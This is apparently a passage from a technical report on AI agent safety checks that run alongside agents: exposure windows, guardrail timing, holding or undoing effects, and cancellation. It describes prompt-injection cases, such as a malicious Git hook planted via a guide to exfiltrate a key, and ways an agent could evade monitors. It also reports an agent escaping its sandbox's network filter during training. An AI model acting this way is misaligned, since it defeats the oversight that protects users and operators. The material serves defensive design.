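The remedy is to check the total before acting. The travel agent could have requested both prices, which changes nothing, and compared their sum with the budget. For refunds, the shop could keep a running total for each customer and have a fast rule check it before every payment. The total has to include refunds still awaiting a verdict, or several requested at once could each pass and together exceed the limit. With a limit of $100 per customer per day, the first two $40 refunds would go through and the third would have to wait.

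### Who labels the tools

A gate based on side effects works only if somebody has labeled the tools correctly. Wang and colleagues based their labels mostly on each benchmark's documentation and on what the tools did when they ran. A company can do the same for tools it wrote itself. For tools from outside suppliers, the easiest label to get is often the supplier's own.

Under the Model Context Protocol, a supplier's program, called a server, can attach four hints to each tool. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to repeat, and whether it interacts with outside systems. By default, a tool without hints is assumed to be one that may make destructive changes. But the standard's current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires the software that runs an agent to treat the hints as untrusted unless they come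 from a trusted server. A dishonest server can label a tool read-only and have it delete files. The protocol's maintainers recommend isolation or network controls wherever an operator needs a guarantee. They also note that most products treat installing a server as a sign of trust.

Many suppliers provide no hints. Trofimov and Novikov collected the hints for 98,291 tools in the protocol's official registry. A single publisher supplied 45% of the tools, and 47.2% of the rest had no hints. An operator who followed the cautious defaults would have to make all of those tools wait, including any that only read data, and would lose part of the time that parallel checking should save. None of the four hints covers whether an action can be undone or who can see its effect before it is final. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) reports a proposal to add hints for reversible effects, access to private data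 and the ability to send data out.

Suppliers' descriptions can be wrong too. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code. They found mismatches in 9.93% of the tools, and about a quarter of those mismatches were mainly undeclared side effects. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on a financial exchange, but its code placed the order immediately. On 400 hand-checked tools, 96% of the mismatches the system flagged were real, and it found 97% of all the real mismatches.

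Mislabeling a change as a read is much worse than the reverse, because the action runs before its check finishes and an error may be permanent. Mislabeling a read as a change only makes the agent wait a few seconds unnecessarily. An operator should therefore make every call to an unfamiliar tool wait for its check until somebody has tested the tool or read its code.

Judging each call in context could catch cases that a fixed label misses, such as a deletion without a backup, but these judgments are sometimes wrong. *StepGuard* correctly classified 95.7% of individual actions on one benchmark and 73.8% on another. An agent that used such a model to decide which actions could run before the safety check finishes would have to wait for the model's decision. Fast rules about the tool, the destination, the amount and the running total avoid this delay.

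## How harm happens before the verdict arrives

Even with careful labels and limits, an agent will sometimes start a harmful action before its safety check has finished. The damage then depends on how much time passes before the verdict arrives and on what the action does in that time.

### What makes up the exposure window

The window consists of three delays. The validator takes *v* seconds to reach a verdict, the order to stop takes *d* seconds to reach the running work, and the work takes *h* seconds to halt:

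exposure window = *v* + *d* + *h*

In the refund example the verdict took five seconds, the order took one, and the agent halted at once, which makes six seconds.

Halting can take much longer. Suppose the agent starts a script to delete inactive customer accounts, but a mistake makes it select active ones. The script deletes 20 accounts a second, works in batches, and checks for a stop order only between batches. The verdict takes five seconds, the order takes one, and the current batch runs for another ten. The window is 16 seconds, so the shop loses 320 accounts.

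A validator five times as fast would shorten the window to 12 seconds and reduce the loss to 240 accounts. Making the script check for a stop order after every account would reduce the loss more, to about 120, even with the slow validator. An operator should therefore measure all three delays before paying for a faster validator.

The verdict time *v* runs from the start of the action, which may be long before the validator looks at it. A supervisor might need only ten seconds to reject a refund, but if the request arrives at the start of a lunch hour, *v* is an hour and ten seconds. The formula also assumes that the validator rejects the action. If the validator wrongly accepts it, the window stays open until somebody notices the mistake some other way.

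### Instant, growing and delayed harm

Some harm is done as soon as the action runs, some grows for as long as the action continues, and some begins only when another person or program acts on the result. The table shows what happens in each case if a faster validator cuts the window from six seconds to three.

| Kind of harm | Example | Six-second window | Three-second window |
|---|---|---|---|
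| Instant | The agent emails one customer's address to another | The address is out | The address is out |
| Growing | A script deletes 20 active accounts a second | 120 accounts lost | 60 accounts lost |
| Delayed | The agent lists the $40 lamp at $4 | 1.7% chance of a sale at $4 | 1.2% chance of a sale at $4 |

The last row assumes that orders for the lamp arrive at random, one every ten minutes on average, and that the shop needs four seconds after the window closes to restore the price. With delayed harm, this repair time counts too, because stopping the agent leaves the wrong price in place. If a person reviewed the change an hour later, a sale at $4 would be almost certain.

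A faster validator reduces growing and delayed harm but cannot prevent instant harm. Suppose the agent publishes an access key, a secret code that lets a program use the shop's payment account. Anyone who sees the key can copy it, and halting the agent doesn't undo that. An early verdict lets the shop cancel and replace the key sooner, but this works only if nobody has used the key in the meantime. To prevent the leak, the shop would have to check the message before it went out.

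How much harm a mistake does before a parallel check finishes depends on how the agent carries it out. A script that deletes 10,000 accounts one at a time, at 20 a second, needs more than eight minutes, so a check that takes five seconds can save nearly all of them. A single database command might delete the same accounts in under a second, before the check finishes, and then only a backup would help. A parallel check is therefore weak protection against the loss of a whole database.

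Delayed harm can also start sooner than an operator expects. A customer may take minutes to notice a wrong price in a shop's listings, but a price-comparison site might copy it automatically within a second. If other programs read what the agent writes, the operator should treat the harm as nearly instant.

### The default in OpenAI's Agents SDK

A developer who uses OpenAI's Agents SDK can unknowingly let an agent cause harm before a safety check finishes. The SDK's input guardrails check the message that starts a run, and by default they run alongside the agent. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a guide to the JavaScript version, warns that the model may already have "run tools" by the time a guardrail is triggered.

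For example, a customer might tell the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. The guardrail and the main model both receive the message at second 0. The model takes two seconds to request the refund and the payment program takes one to send it, so the money is gone by second 3. The guardrail finishes at second 5 and raises an error.

An input guardrail has a small advantage over a check of the refund, because it can run while the model is still deciding what to do. If it finishes within the first two seconds in this example, no tool has run yet. A classifier that answers in a fraction of a second would usually finish in time, but a second language model that reasons about the message might not. The protection depends on the speed of both the guardrail and the main model, so a developer who switches to a faster main model could lose it without changing the guardrail.

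In March 2025, a developer proposed in *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete* (rach, 2025) that the agent should not start until its guardrails had finished. The example was an agent with access to a file system and a guardrail meant to stop it from deleting files. In version 0.0.7 of the toolkit, the agent's first step ran at the same time as the guardrail, so the agent could delete a file before the guardrail stopped it.

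A maintainer closed the proposal three days later, saying the toolkit was working as intended and documented. Developers who wanted the check to finish first could run it in their own code and start the agent only if it passed. When rach asked why this was the default, the maintainer answered "for latency". By the time the check passes, the agent has already made progress.

That is correct about the time saved, but it doesn't address the worry about deleted files. The saving is smaller than in the earlier overlap examples because an input guardrail runs only at the start. In a ten-step task with 3-second steps, waiting for one 2-second guardrail lengthens the total from 30 seconds to 32. The default is easier to justify in a chat, where the customer would wait those two seconds before seeing any reply.

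A later bug report, on version 0.1.0, described a different failure. The guardrail detected the forbidden request and raised its error, but the log showed tools still running afterwards. A faster guardrail might not have helped, because the signal to stop did not reach the running tools.

OpenAI still runs the safety check in parallel with the agent by default, but now offers a setting that makes the agent wait for the check to finish. With the setting on, the agent doesn't run its model or call any tools when a message is rejected.

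Waiting for an input guardrail does not prevent every harmful action. The guardrail checks only the user's first message, so it cannot catch hostile instructions in a web page that the agent opens later. It also runs only if its agent is the first in the workflow. If a reception agent passes the customer to a refund agent, an input guardrail on the refund agent never runs. An output guardrail checks only the final answer, after the tools have finished.

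For actions with side effects, OpenAI now tells developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the effect. This check, called a tool guardrail, runs every time the agent calls the tool, before the tool executes. It can skip the call and send the agent a message explaining why. In the refund example, it would check the $1,000 amount before any money moved.

Tool guardrails cover functions that the developer has written, but not the toolkit's built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands (text commands to the operating system) or applying changes to files. Those built-in tools can do far more damage than most custom functions. OpenAI suggests getting human approval before shell commands and file edits. For cybersecurity work, it advises developers to check every sensitive call before it runs and to refuse the call if the review times out.

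### Checking once, just before the reply

*AgentDoG 1.5* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) places the check even later. AgentDoG 1.5 is a family of small guard models from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The researchers attached it to OpenClaw, an agent that works across a user's files, websites and applications. A separate program records the agent's messages, tool calls and results as it works. Once the agent has drafted its final reply, the software holds the draft while the guard model reads the whole record. The user then receives either the reply or a replacement.

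By the time the guard starts reading the reply, every tool call in the task has already run. The software holds back only the reply. If the shop used this arrangement, the agent would already have issued the refund and sent the email, and a rejection would only stop it from announcing them in the chat.

The researchers chose this position partly for speed. They note that long tasks can involve dozens or hundreds of tool calls, so the delay from checking after each one would add up. In one test, the larger of two guard models began its answer after 0.29 seconds but took about 8.8 seconds to finish, because it wrote an analysis of about 409 tokens (pieces of words) at roughly 0.02 seconds each. Fifty such checks would add more than seven minutes to a task, compared with 8.8 seconds for a single check at the end.

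Reading the whole record also lets the guard detect harm spread over several steps, such as the twenty $40 refunds that each looked acceptable, but by then the last refund has gone out.

Liu and colleagues tested the guard only on cases where blocking the final reply could still prevent the harm. They kept just 35 cases from one benchmark, CIK-Bench, because many of the original attacks caused harm through side effects that occurred before the final reply. The table gives the number of unsafe replies that reached the user.

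| Benchmark | No guard | Larger AgentDoG 1.5 model | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety, financial tasks | 9 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| AgentHazard, leaks of hidden instructions | 109 of 260 | 70 of 260 | 109 of 260 |
| CIK-Bench, selected cases | 33 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 14 of 35 |

The guard clearly helped, although many unsafe replies still got through. A check at this point suits the AgentHazard cases, because a hidden instruction that appears only in the reply doesn't leak until the reply is sent. The financial cases are harder to interpret, because a reply counts as unsafe if it indicates that the agent has already completed a harmful financial action. If the reply is true, blocking it doesn't bring the money back, and the user may take longer to find out that it's gone.

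Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the guard cannot fully prevent harm from side effects that occur before its verdict. They recommend combining it with checks on selected tool calls, permission limits, and human approval for high-risk actions.

### Counting actions during a review

Delays are easier to compare when measured by the number of actions an agent takes before the verdict arrives. An agent that acts every two seconds takes three actions during a six-second delay and 900 during a half-hour delay.

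OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors its models during training and testing. Fast classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which read the model's actions and any available reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring flags concerning activity. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, the system pages staff, who have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are supposed to pause the activity.

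According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a system the company described in November halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. The 30-minute limit covers a different part of the window, so the two figures do not show that OpenAI has become fifty times faster at stopping a harmful action.

| Delay | Starts | Ends | Limit | Actions at one every two seconds |
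|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the alarm | monitoring brings up concerning activity | staff receive an alert | 30 minutes | 900 |
| Ruling out a false alarm | staff receive a top-priority alert | staff pause the activity | 30 minutes | 900 |
| Stopping the job | somebody or something decides to stop it | model output ends | 35 seconds | 17 |

If every stage took its full time, the agent could take about 1,817 actions after the monitoring first detected something. Fewer than 1% of them would fall within the final 35 seconds, so making the halt instant would hardly change the total. Most cases should be quicker because the table lists limits, not averages. The number of actions also depends on the agent's pace. At 3.75 seconds per step, the speed of the GPT-5.5 agent in the guard-model timings described earlier, an agent could take 480 actions in half an hour and nine in 35 seconds.

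The final delay matters when no person has to decide whether to pause a job. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring models can raise an alert or pause a job directly, depending on the risk. If a monitor pauses a job within seconds of seeing a problem, the 35 seconds may be most of the time in which the agent can do harm.

凤凰网科技 also explains why the stop is delayed. The monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The permission check uses a cache, a temporary store of earlier answers, which causes the delay. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and wants the stop to be immediate. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the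 software refuses all such requests until the service returns.

This mechanism cuts off the model, which stops an agent that needs the model to choose each action. But the agent may have already started a program that needs no further model output, such as the account-deleting script. That script could keep deleting accounts after the agent had stopped, unless something also ended it.

The number of actions an agent takes is only a rough measure of harm. It could take 900 actions that read files and change nothing, or it could publish a payment key in its first action.

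### An alert in 12 minutes and a stop after 2.5 hours

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 shows how long the last parts of the window can be. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the timeline from the company's own report. During training, an agent found a gap in the network filter around its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot.

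| Time since the first successful question | Event |
|---|---|
| about 12 minutes | The monitoring system raises an alert |
| about 15 minutes | A staff member acknowledges the alert |
| about 2 hours 42 minutes | Staff end the training run by hand |

The run should have stopped automatically after the alert, but it did not. Detection took about 7% of the window, and the failed stop accounted for nearly all the rest. A validator that flagged the first question instantly would have shortened the window by only 12 minutes. At one action every two seconds, an agent could take 4,860 actions in the full window, 4,500 of them after the alert.

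The incident combined instant and growing harm. Once the agent sent its first question, the information in it had left the sandbox and nobody could recall it. With each further question, the agent could send out more information or get more help. A working stop would have limited this later harm. If staff had decided to end the run when they acknowledged the alert, and a system like Control Room had then cut off the model within 35 seconds, the window would have lasted about 16 minutes, a tenth of its actual length.

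Only a check that ran before the first question was sent could have stopped it, and the agent got past the network filter, which was such a check. A blocking check removes the exposure window only for actions it covers and judges correctly. The parallel monitor was still useful because it caught what the filter had missed, but it depended on a stop mechanism that failed when OpenAI needed it.

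## Holding an action's effects until the verdict

To prevent irreversible harm, a check only has to finish before the action's effect becomes irreversible, so the action can start before the check is done. Holding uses the time between the start of the action and the point where its effect becomes irreversible. In the refund example, the refund and the email waited in a queue while the agent kept working. Held effects also meet the third condition of Fareed's admissibility test.

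### Withholding output in operating systems

The technique comes from research on programs that keep their files on a remote server. Before such a program opens a file, it may have to check with the server that its local copy is current, and it normally waits for the reply. *Speculative Execution in a Distributed File System* (Nightingale, Chen and Flinn, 2005) describes Speculator, an addition to the Linux operating system that saves a snapshot of the program and lets it continue as if the copy were current. If the copy turns out to be out of date, Speculator restores the snapshot and the program tries again. Saving a snapshot of a small program took 52 microseconds, much less than a trip across the network.

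Speculator holds a program's output to the screen or network until the server confirms the guesses that output depends on. If a second program reads a file that the first one wrote based on a guess, Speculator holds the second program's output too. It cannot hold the effects of some operations, such as restarting the computer, so the program must wait for the server's answer before performing them. In the researchers' benchmarks, a widely used file system ran more than twice as fast with Speculator over a local network and more than 14 times as fast over a connection with a 30-millisecond delay.

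*Rethink the Sync* (Nightingale, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2006) applied the same rule to saving data on a disk. A careful program waits until the disk has stored each change, so that a power cut can't erase a change the user has seen confirmed. The paper's file system lets the program continue immediately but keeps the confirmation off the screen until the data is safe, so the user can't tell the difference. The file system ran within 7% of the speed of one that never waits, and up to about 100 times as fast as one that waits for every change.

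The file system saved a change immediately if some output was waiting for it. Otherwise, it could group changes for up to five seconds. A validator could similarly check at once when an email is ready to go out, and otherwise check several file edits together.

Nightingale, Peek and colleagues then used Speculator for security checks in *Parallelizing Security Checks on Commodity Hardware* (2008). Their system, Speck, let a program run ahead on one processor core while other cores checked what it had just done. If a check failed, Speck reversed the program's changes and shut it down. On an eight-core computer, Speck made programs run 7.5 times as fast under a check for leaks of sensitive data, 2.8 times as fast under virus scanning, and twice as fast under a check that follows untrusted input through a program.

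Speck gave each check an exact replay of the program, so that running late would not change the verdict. The only benefit of running checks late was speed. When the validator has to judge what an agent is trying to do, a later check may also be based on better evidence.

### How KAIROS holds an agent's effects

Hempel and colleagues run the agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and network connection. KAIROS sits at the edge of that machine, where every change to the user's working files and every network request has to pass, whether it comes from a tool call or from a script the agent wrote. A check on tool calls alone could miss what such a script does.

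For each effect, the operator's rules lead to one of three decisions:

- **Refuse.** A rule forbids the effect outright, such as deleting a project's history.
- **Release.** The values that steer the effect, such as the recipient or the command, come from a trusted source, and the data may go to that destination.
- **Defer.** The rules cannot settle the matter, so KAIROS holds the effect for a second validator.

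For example, KAIROS immediately releases a request that sends only public data to an address the user named in the task, but defers the same request if the agent found the address in an email.

The second validator is normally a separate language model without tools, although a person can take its place. It reads the user's task, the agent's actions so far and the origin of each value. It cannot overturn a refusal by the rules. If it fails or gives an unreadable answer, KAIROS treats that as a rejection.

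How KAIROS holds an effect depends on what the agent needs in order to continue.

| What the agent does | While the verdict is pending | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Writes or deletes a file | The change exists only in a copy that the agent works on | KAIROS discards the change |
| Sends a request that changes something, such as posting a message | The request waits, and the agent gets a stand-in reply | The request never goes out |
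| Sends a request whose answer it needs, such as fetching a page | The agent waits | The request never goes out |

Suppose the refund email has to include a reference number from the payment program. No stand-in can supply that number, so the agent cannot finish the email until the real refund has gone through. In that case, holding the refund saves no time compared with a blocking check.

When later actions build on a held effect, KAIROS holds them as a group. The validator must decide before anything based on a stand-in reply can leave the machine. The prototype keeps only one group open at a time, so if a new effect needs a separate hold, the validator has to settle the open group first. This means it can't always wait for more evidence.

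After a rejection, KAIROS discards the changed files and the waiting requests, but it cannot restore the agent's earlier state the way Speculator restored a program's. The agent's context may still contain a success message for an email that was never sent. KAIROS therefore sends the agent a list of the withheld effects and asks it to continue with the rest of the task.

### A malicious hook, from proposal to refusal

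Hempel and colleagues illustrate the method with a pre-commit hook, a script that the version-control tool Git runs automatically before it records a set of changes to a programmer's code. Many projects use these hooks to catch formatting errors, but an attacker can use one to run code on a programmer's computer repeatedly.

In the example, Alice asks an agent to set up a project, and the agent consults a guide that an attacker, Eve, has written.

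1. The guide tells the agent to install a pre-commit hook, and the agent tries to write the file.
2. The instruction comes from an untrusted source, so the rules cannot approve the write. They don't forbid it either, because legitimate guides give the same instruction. KAIROS defers it.
3. The hook goes into the agent's copy of the project. Alice's real files stay unchanged, and the agent continues as if it had installed the hook.
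4. The agent records its changes, which runs the hook.
5. The hook tries to send Alice's private key to an outside address. The rules refuse this request, so the key never leaves the machine.
6. The validator now knows what the hook was for and rejects the write from step 2. KAIROS discards the hook.

A validator that had to decide at step 2 could either refuse the write, which would break every legitimate setup that needs a hook, or allow it, which would leave Eve's hook in Alice's project even after the refusal at step 5. The hook would then run the next time Alice recorded a change.

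### Why waiting can improve the verdict

Suppose agents are following 100 guides, each with a hook to install, and five of the hooks are malicious. A validator that can't distinguish the malicious hooks from the legitimate ones can refuse all 100, which breaks 95 legitimate setups, or allow all 100, which lets in five attacks. If it waits until each hook has run, and four of the malicious ones misbehave during the task, it can stop those four without breaking any legitimate setups.

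The fifth hook shows the limit of this argument. An attacker who knows about the monitor could write a hook that does nothing for a month, or that acts only on Alice's own computer. Waiting would then reveal nothing, and the validator would have to judge the hook by its code. A longer wait can also expose the validator to more of the attacker's text, which may be written to make the action look harmless.

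A validator that checks one call at a time sometimes misses decisive evidence from earlier calls that an action is harmful. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs that contain an access key, summarizes them and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. Each step is reasonable by itself, but together they may publish the key. Cordon records which results came from which earlier ones and holds the message while it checks the whole chain.

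Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows in which the harm often depended on several steps. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in every one. Checks modeled on existing defenses stopped 14 in time, detected five afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the workflows to expose gaps in existing defenses, so the results show that such gaps exist but not how common they are in ordinary work.

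A formal argument also supports monitors that can hold effects. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) compared monitors by what they can do to a program's stream of actions. The weakest kind can only let actions through or stop the program. An edit automaton can also suppress actions and insert its own, so it can hold an action back and release it later.

Suppose the shop's policy is that the agent may promise a refund only if it also issues the refund. After sending the promise, the agent violates the policy until it issues the refund. A monitor that can only allow an action or stop the agent has to decide when the agent tries to send the promise. If it stops the agent, it prevents runs that would have complied. If it allows the promise, the agent may crash before issuing the refund. An edit automaton instead suppresses the promise until the agent requests the refund, then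 releases both. If the agent never requests the refund, the customer never sees the promise.

The stop-only monitor can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which are rules whose violations no later action can repair. "Never open this file" is one, but the refund policy is not. An edit automaton can enforce both.

A monitor has this advantage only if it is free to delay actions. Ligatti and colleagues also define a stricter standard, under which the monitor must let each valid action through before it checks the next. They say this standard is often the right one when a program needs an action to return a value before it can continue. The requests that KAIROS has to block are of this kind. The formal result covers only which rules a monitor can enforce, not whether a validator's verdicts are right.

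### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Hempel and colleagues tested KAIROS on three benchmarks that hide hostile instructions in the content an agent reads. AgentDojo simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a chat workspace. AgentDyn uses open-ended tasks in which the agent has to plan each step as it goes. AutoDojo adds an attacker that rewrites each hostile instruction over six rounds to get past the defense.

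| Benchmark | Agent model | Attacks that succeeded, no defense | With KAIROS | Ordinary tasks completed, no defense | With KAIROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

Other defenses can stop even more attacks, but the agent then completes fewer tasks. One of them, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent starts. On AgentDojo, it let 0.2% of attacks succeed, and the agent completed only 38.0% of ordinary tasks.

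The attacks that still succeeded on AutoDojo exploited tasks in which the user asks the agent to follow a document. The validator treated the attacker's instructions in that document as the user's own.

In ordinary runs on AgentDojo, the rules released 83% of effects without calling the language-model validator. The validator wrongly rejected only one of the effects it checked in those runs. Its calls increased token use by 17.7%.

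Hempel and colleagues also tested a strict version that refused everything it would otherwise have deferred. It stopped about as many attacks as the full system, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks, half as many. The rules therefore provided nearly all the security on this benchmark, while holding effects and using the second validator let the agent complete more ordinary tasks.

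The strict version removed both holding and the second validator, so the test cannot show how much each contributed. A fairer test of holding would keep the same validator but make the agent wait for each verdict. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge that none of the benchmarks includes an attack made up of individually legitimate steps. KAIROS performed well as a defense, but the claim that later evidence improves verdicts still rests mainly on examples like Eve's hook and on the workflows built for Cordon.

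On AgentDyn tasks that included attacks, the agent completed 37.1% with KAIROS and 55.5% with no defense. Hempel and colleagues attribute the drop to later steps that needed the real result of a held effect. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. An agent that normally completed half of such tasks would therefore complete 45% after one hold and 31% after two or more. Holds accumulate partly because approving one effect doesn't make the underlying information trusted. For example, if the agent uses the same email address again, KAIROS holds that action too.

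The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so the researchers replaced the virtual machine with an adapter that turned each simulated call into an event for KAIROS to judge. They ran each configuration once, with agents older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026. A stronger agent might cope better with a missing result. But KAIROS traces information by matching text, so a stronger agent working against its user might also be better at evading it by disguising a stolen key.

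The KAIROS tests measured the system's overhead, but not how much time the agent gained by continuing to work while effects were held. The operating-system results make it plausible that holding effects saves agents time, but the KAIROS tests don't establish this.

### Three other ways to decide what waits

KAIROS holds only the effects that its rules can't settle, while Cordon holds all of a task's file changes and outgoing actions and checks them together at the end. This gives the validator the most complete evidence, but a harmless email written in the first minute of an hour-long task can't be sent until the whole task has been checked. Cordon also runs at the point where the agent calls its tools, so it has to reject or flag any tool that can't describe its own effects.

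*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds an action's effects only if they cannot be undone. When the system books a trip, it reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately because it can cancel them later. It holds the confirmation email and tells the agent that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

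In 500 trials where the email should not have been sent, Atomix sent none, and it sent all 500 emails in a matching set of valid cases. A system that relied on compensation alone sent 400 of the 500 invalid emails. But Atomix depends on correct labels. With the email tool deliberately mislabeled, it sent 300 of the 500 invalid emails.

Atomix releases effects when a group of actions is complete and no earlier work can still conflict with it. It does not judge whether an email is appropriate, although developers can add a validator at the point of release. It also cannot guarantee that several held effects all succeed. If a task ends with an email and a bank transfer, the system must release one first. The email may go out and the transfer then fail, which would break the refund policy described above even though the monitor held both.

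*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that holds a change so that it can inspect what the change actually did. Suppose a company approves marking invoice 4711 as paid. The agent sends exactly that command, but the database automatically creates a notification whenever an invoice changes. A check of the command alone would find nothing wrong. EffectMatch runs the command in a private transaction, finds the unapproved notification among the resulting changes, and cancels both the invoice update and the notification.

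On 206 simulated business tasks, each run three times, EffectMatch committed all 618 correct results. When the researchers made the agent's calls skip or repeat a write, direct execution saved 492 wrong results and EffectMatch saved none. But for these tests they gave EffectMatch the correct result of each task in advance. A company would have to specify the permitted changes itself, which is practical for an invoice and much harder for an open-ended request. Some outside services don't let EffectMatch inspect a change before it takes effect, so it can only check afterwards and stop later steps from building on a mistake.

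### Optimistic rollups

Some financial systems hold effects for days. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many independent computers. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) emphasizes that nobody can simply reverse a transaction once it is final. Because blockchains can be slow and expensive, developers have built rollups, which execute transactions elsewhere and settle the results on the main chain.

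An optimistic rollup posts its results without first proving them correct. Anyone may challenge a result during a fixed period, often about a week, and a successful challenge cancels it. In the meantime, people using the rollup can trade with each other within seconds. If a trade depends on an invalid result, the rollup can cancel that trade and everything that followed from it.

The rollup does, however, hold each withdrawal until the challenge period ends, because it cannot control money that has reached the main chain. Users, like an agent in a virtual machine, can act quickly inside the system and have to wait only when an effect is about to leave it.

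A user who can't wait a week can often get the money early from a trader, who charges a fee and collects the withdrawal later. The trader risks the withdrawal being invalid, but can reduce that risk by recomputing the rollup's results. An operator has no such calculation for deciding whether a customer deserves a refund, so an early payment would carry more risk.

Rollups also make a result final if nobody challenges it in time. This is reasonable as long as at least one honest party is watching and able to object. An agent's held actions may have only one validator, so if the operator copied the rollup's default, every held email would be sent whenever that validator crashed. KAIROS would reject those emails instead.

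## Undoing an action after it is rejected

When a validator rejects an action that has already started, the software can cancel the action if it has not yet taken effect. If it has, the software must roll it back or, if nothing can restore the earlier state, compensate for it.

### Cancelling, rollback and compensation

The table shows the remedies for each of the support agent's four actions.

| Action | Cancelling | Rollback | Compensation |
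|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | Drop the request before it goes out | Delete the result from the agent's context | Rarely needed |
| Drafting the reply | Stop the model mid-draft | Delete the draft | Not needed |
| Refunding $40 | Withdraw the payment while it is pending | Not possible once the customer has the money | Charge the customer $40 or ask for it back |
| Emailing the customer | Remove the email from the outgoing queue | Not possible | Send a correction |

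The software can always restore the agent's context to an earlier point, because the context is only data. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that the outside world can be only partly restored, depending on what the agent did. It calls an action compensable if nothing reverses it exactly but a further action leads to an acceptable state. That state can still leave someone worse off. For example, a shop that takes back $40 has balanced its books, but the customer may have spent the money.

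Few agents can undo much of what they do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, calls rollback "the rarest capability". Two widely used agent benchmarks, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an action was correct but not whether the system could trace and undo a wrong one.

### Sagas

In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed organizing compensation with sagas. A saga splits a long transaction into smaller ones that take effect immediately, and pairs each with a compensating transaction. If a step fails, the software compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. For example, if an agent books a flight and a hotel but then cannot book a train, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight.

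The software needs a longer list of undo actions when a rejection comes late. In a saga, a failed step leaves nothing of its own to undo. But if a validator rejects step 3 after the agent has finished step 5, the software may have to reverse steps 5, 4 and 3. It needs to reverse steps 2 and 1 as well only if the whole task has to be abandoned. Other people can also see and act on the result of each step before the saga ends, which the 1981 database design prevented.

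*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to groups of language-model agents. When planning a trip, the system stores each booking with its cancellation procedure, along with a graph of the dependencies between bookings. If a booking fails, the software runs the necessary cancellations and has the model replan only the affected part of the trip. Cancelling may cost a fee, so the traveler can still lose money. Separate validators check the plans because the planning model can lose track of earlier constraints.

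Chang and Geng compared SagaLLM with four models on four planning problems in March 2025. In one, friends were driving from an airport to a wedding when an accident tripled travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1 sent the driver, Pat, to the airport at 1:00, although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. Claude 3.7 detected the accident alert but did not increase Pat's travel time. OpenAI's o1 produced a workable schedule without accounting for whether Pat had already passed the accident. SagaLLM kept a permanent record of completed actions, so it could apply the delay to only the remaining part of the drive.

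These examples show why a record of completed actions should be kept outside the model's context. They are weak evidence of how often compensation works, because the paper gives individual schedules instead of success rates and the problems involved no real bookings. The models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

### When a stop order does not reach the work

Cancelling an agent may not cancel everything it has started. *Stop Means Stop*, by Sajjad Khan, found this problem in all six agent frameworks it tested. In the five Python frameworks, including OpenAI's Agents SDK, a tool running on a background thread could still take effect after the framework had reported the cancellation. In the JavaScript framework, this happened even with tools that didn't use a background thread. Khan also collected public bug reports, some of which describe cancellations that never reached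 the deepest sub-agent.

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must approve each external change immediately before a tool makes it. When an operator cancels a run, SoundGate marks the run as cancelled and refuses all its later requests. A background thread may keep computing, but SoundGate stops it from sending an email or payment. SoundGate blocked these late changes in the cancellation tests on all six frameworks.

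In 20 simulated customer-service tasks, SoundGate blocked no legitimate writes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write, a negligible delay in tasks that typically took 30 to 40 seconds. In a larger test, four models performed tasks chosen to provoke a failure in which one action waits for approval while another from the same step goes ahead. An action took effect during the approval pause, before a rejection could stop it, in 215 of 1,200 runs without SoundGate and in no runs with it.

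SoundGate protects only the tools that request permission from it. An operator can block other network access so that a tool nobody connected to SoundGate fails instead of running unchecked. But SoundGate can't recall a payment it has already released, and it could stop the account-deleting script partway only if the script requested permission for each deletion or batch.

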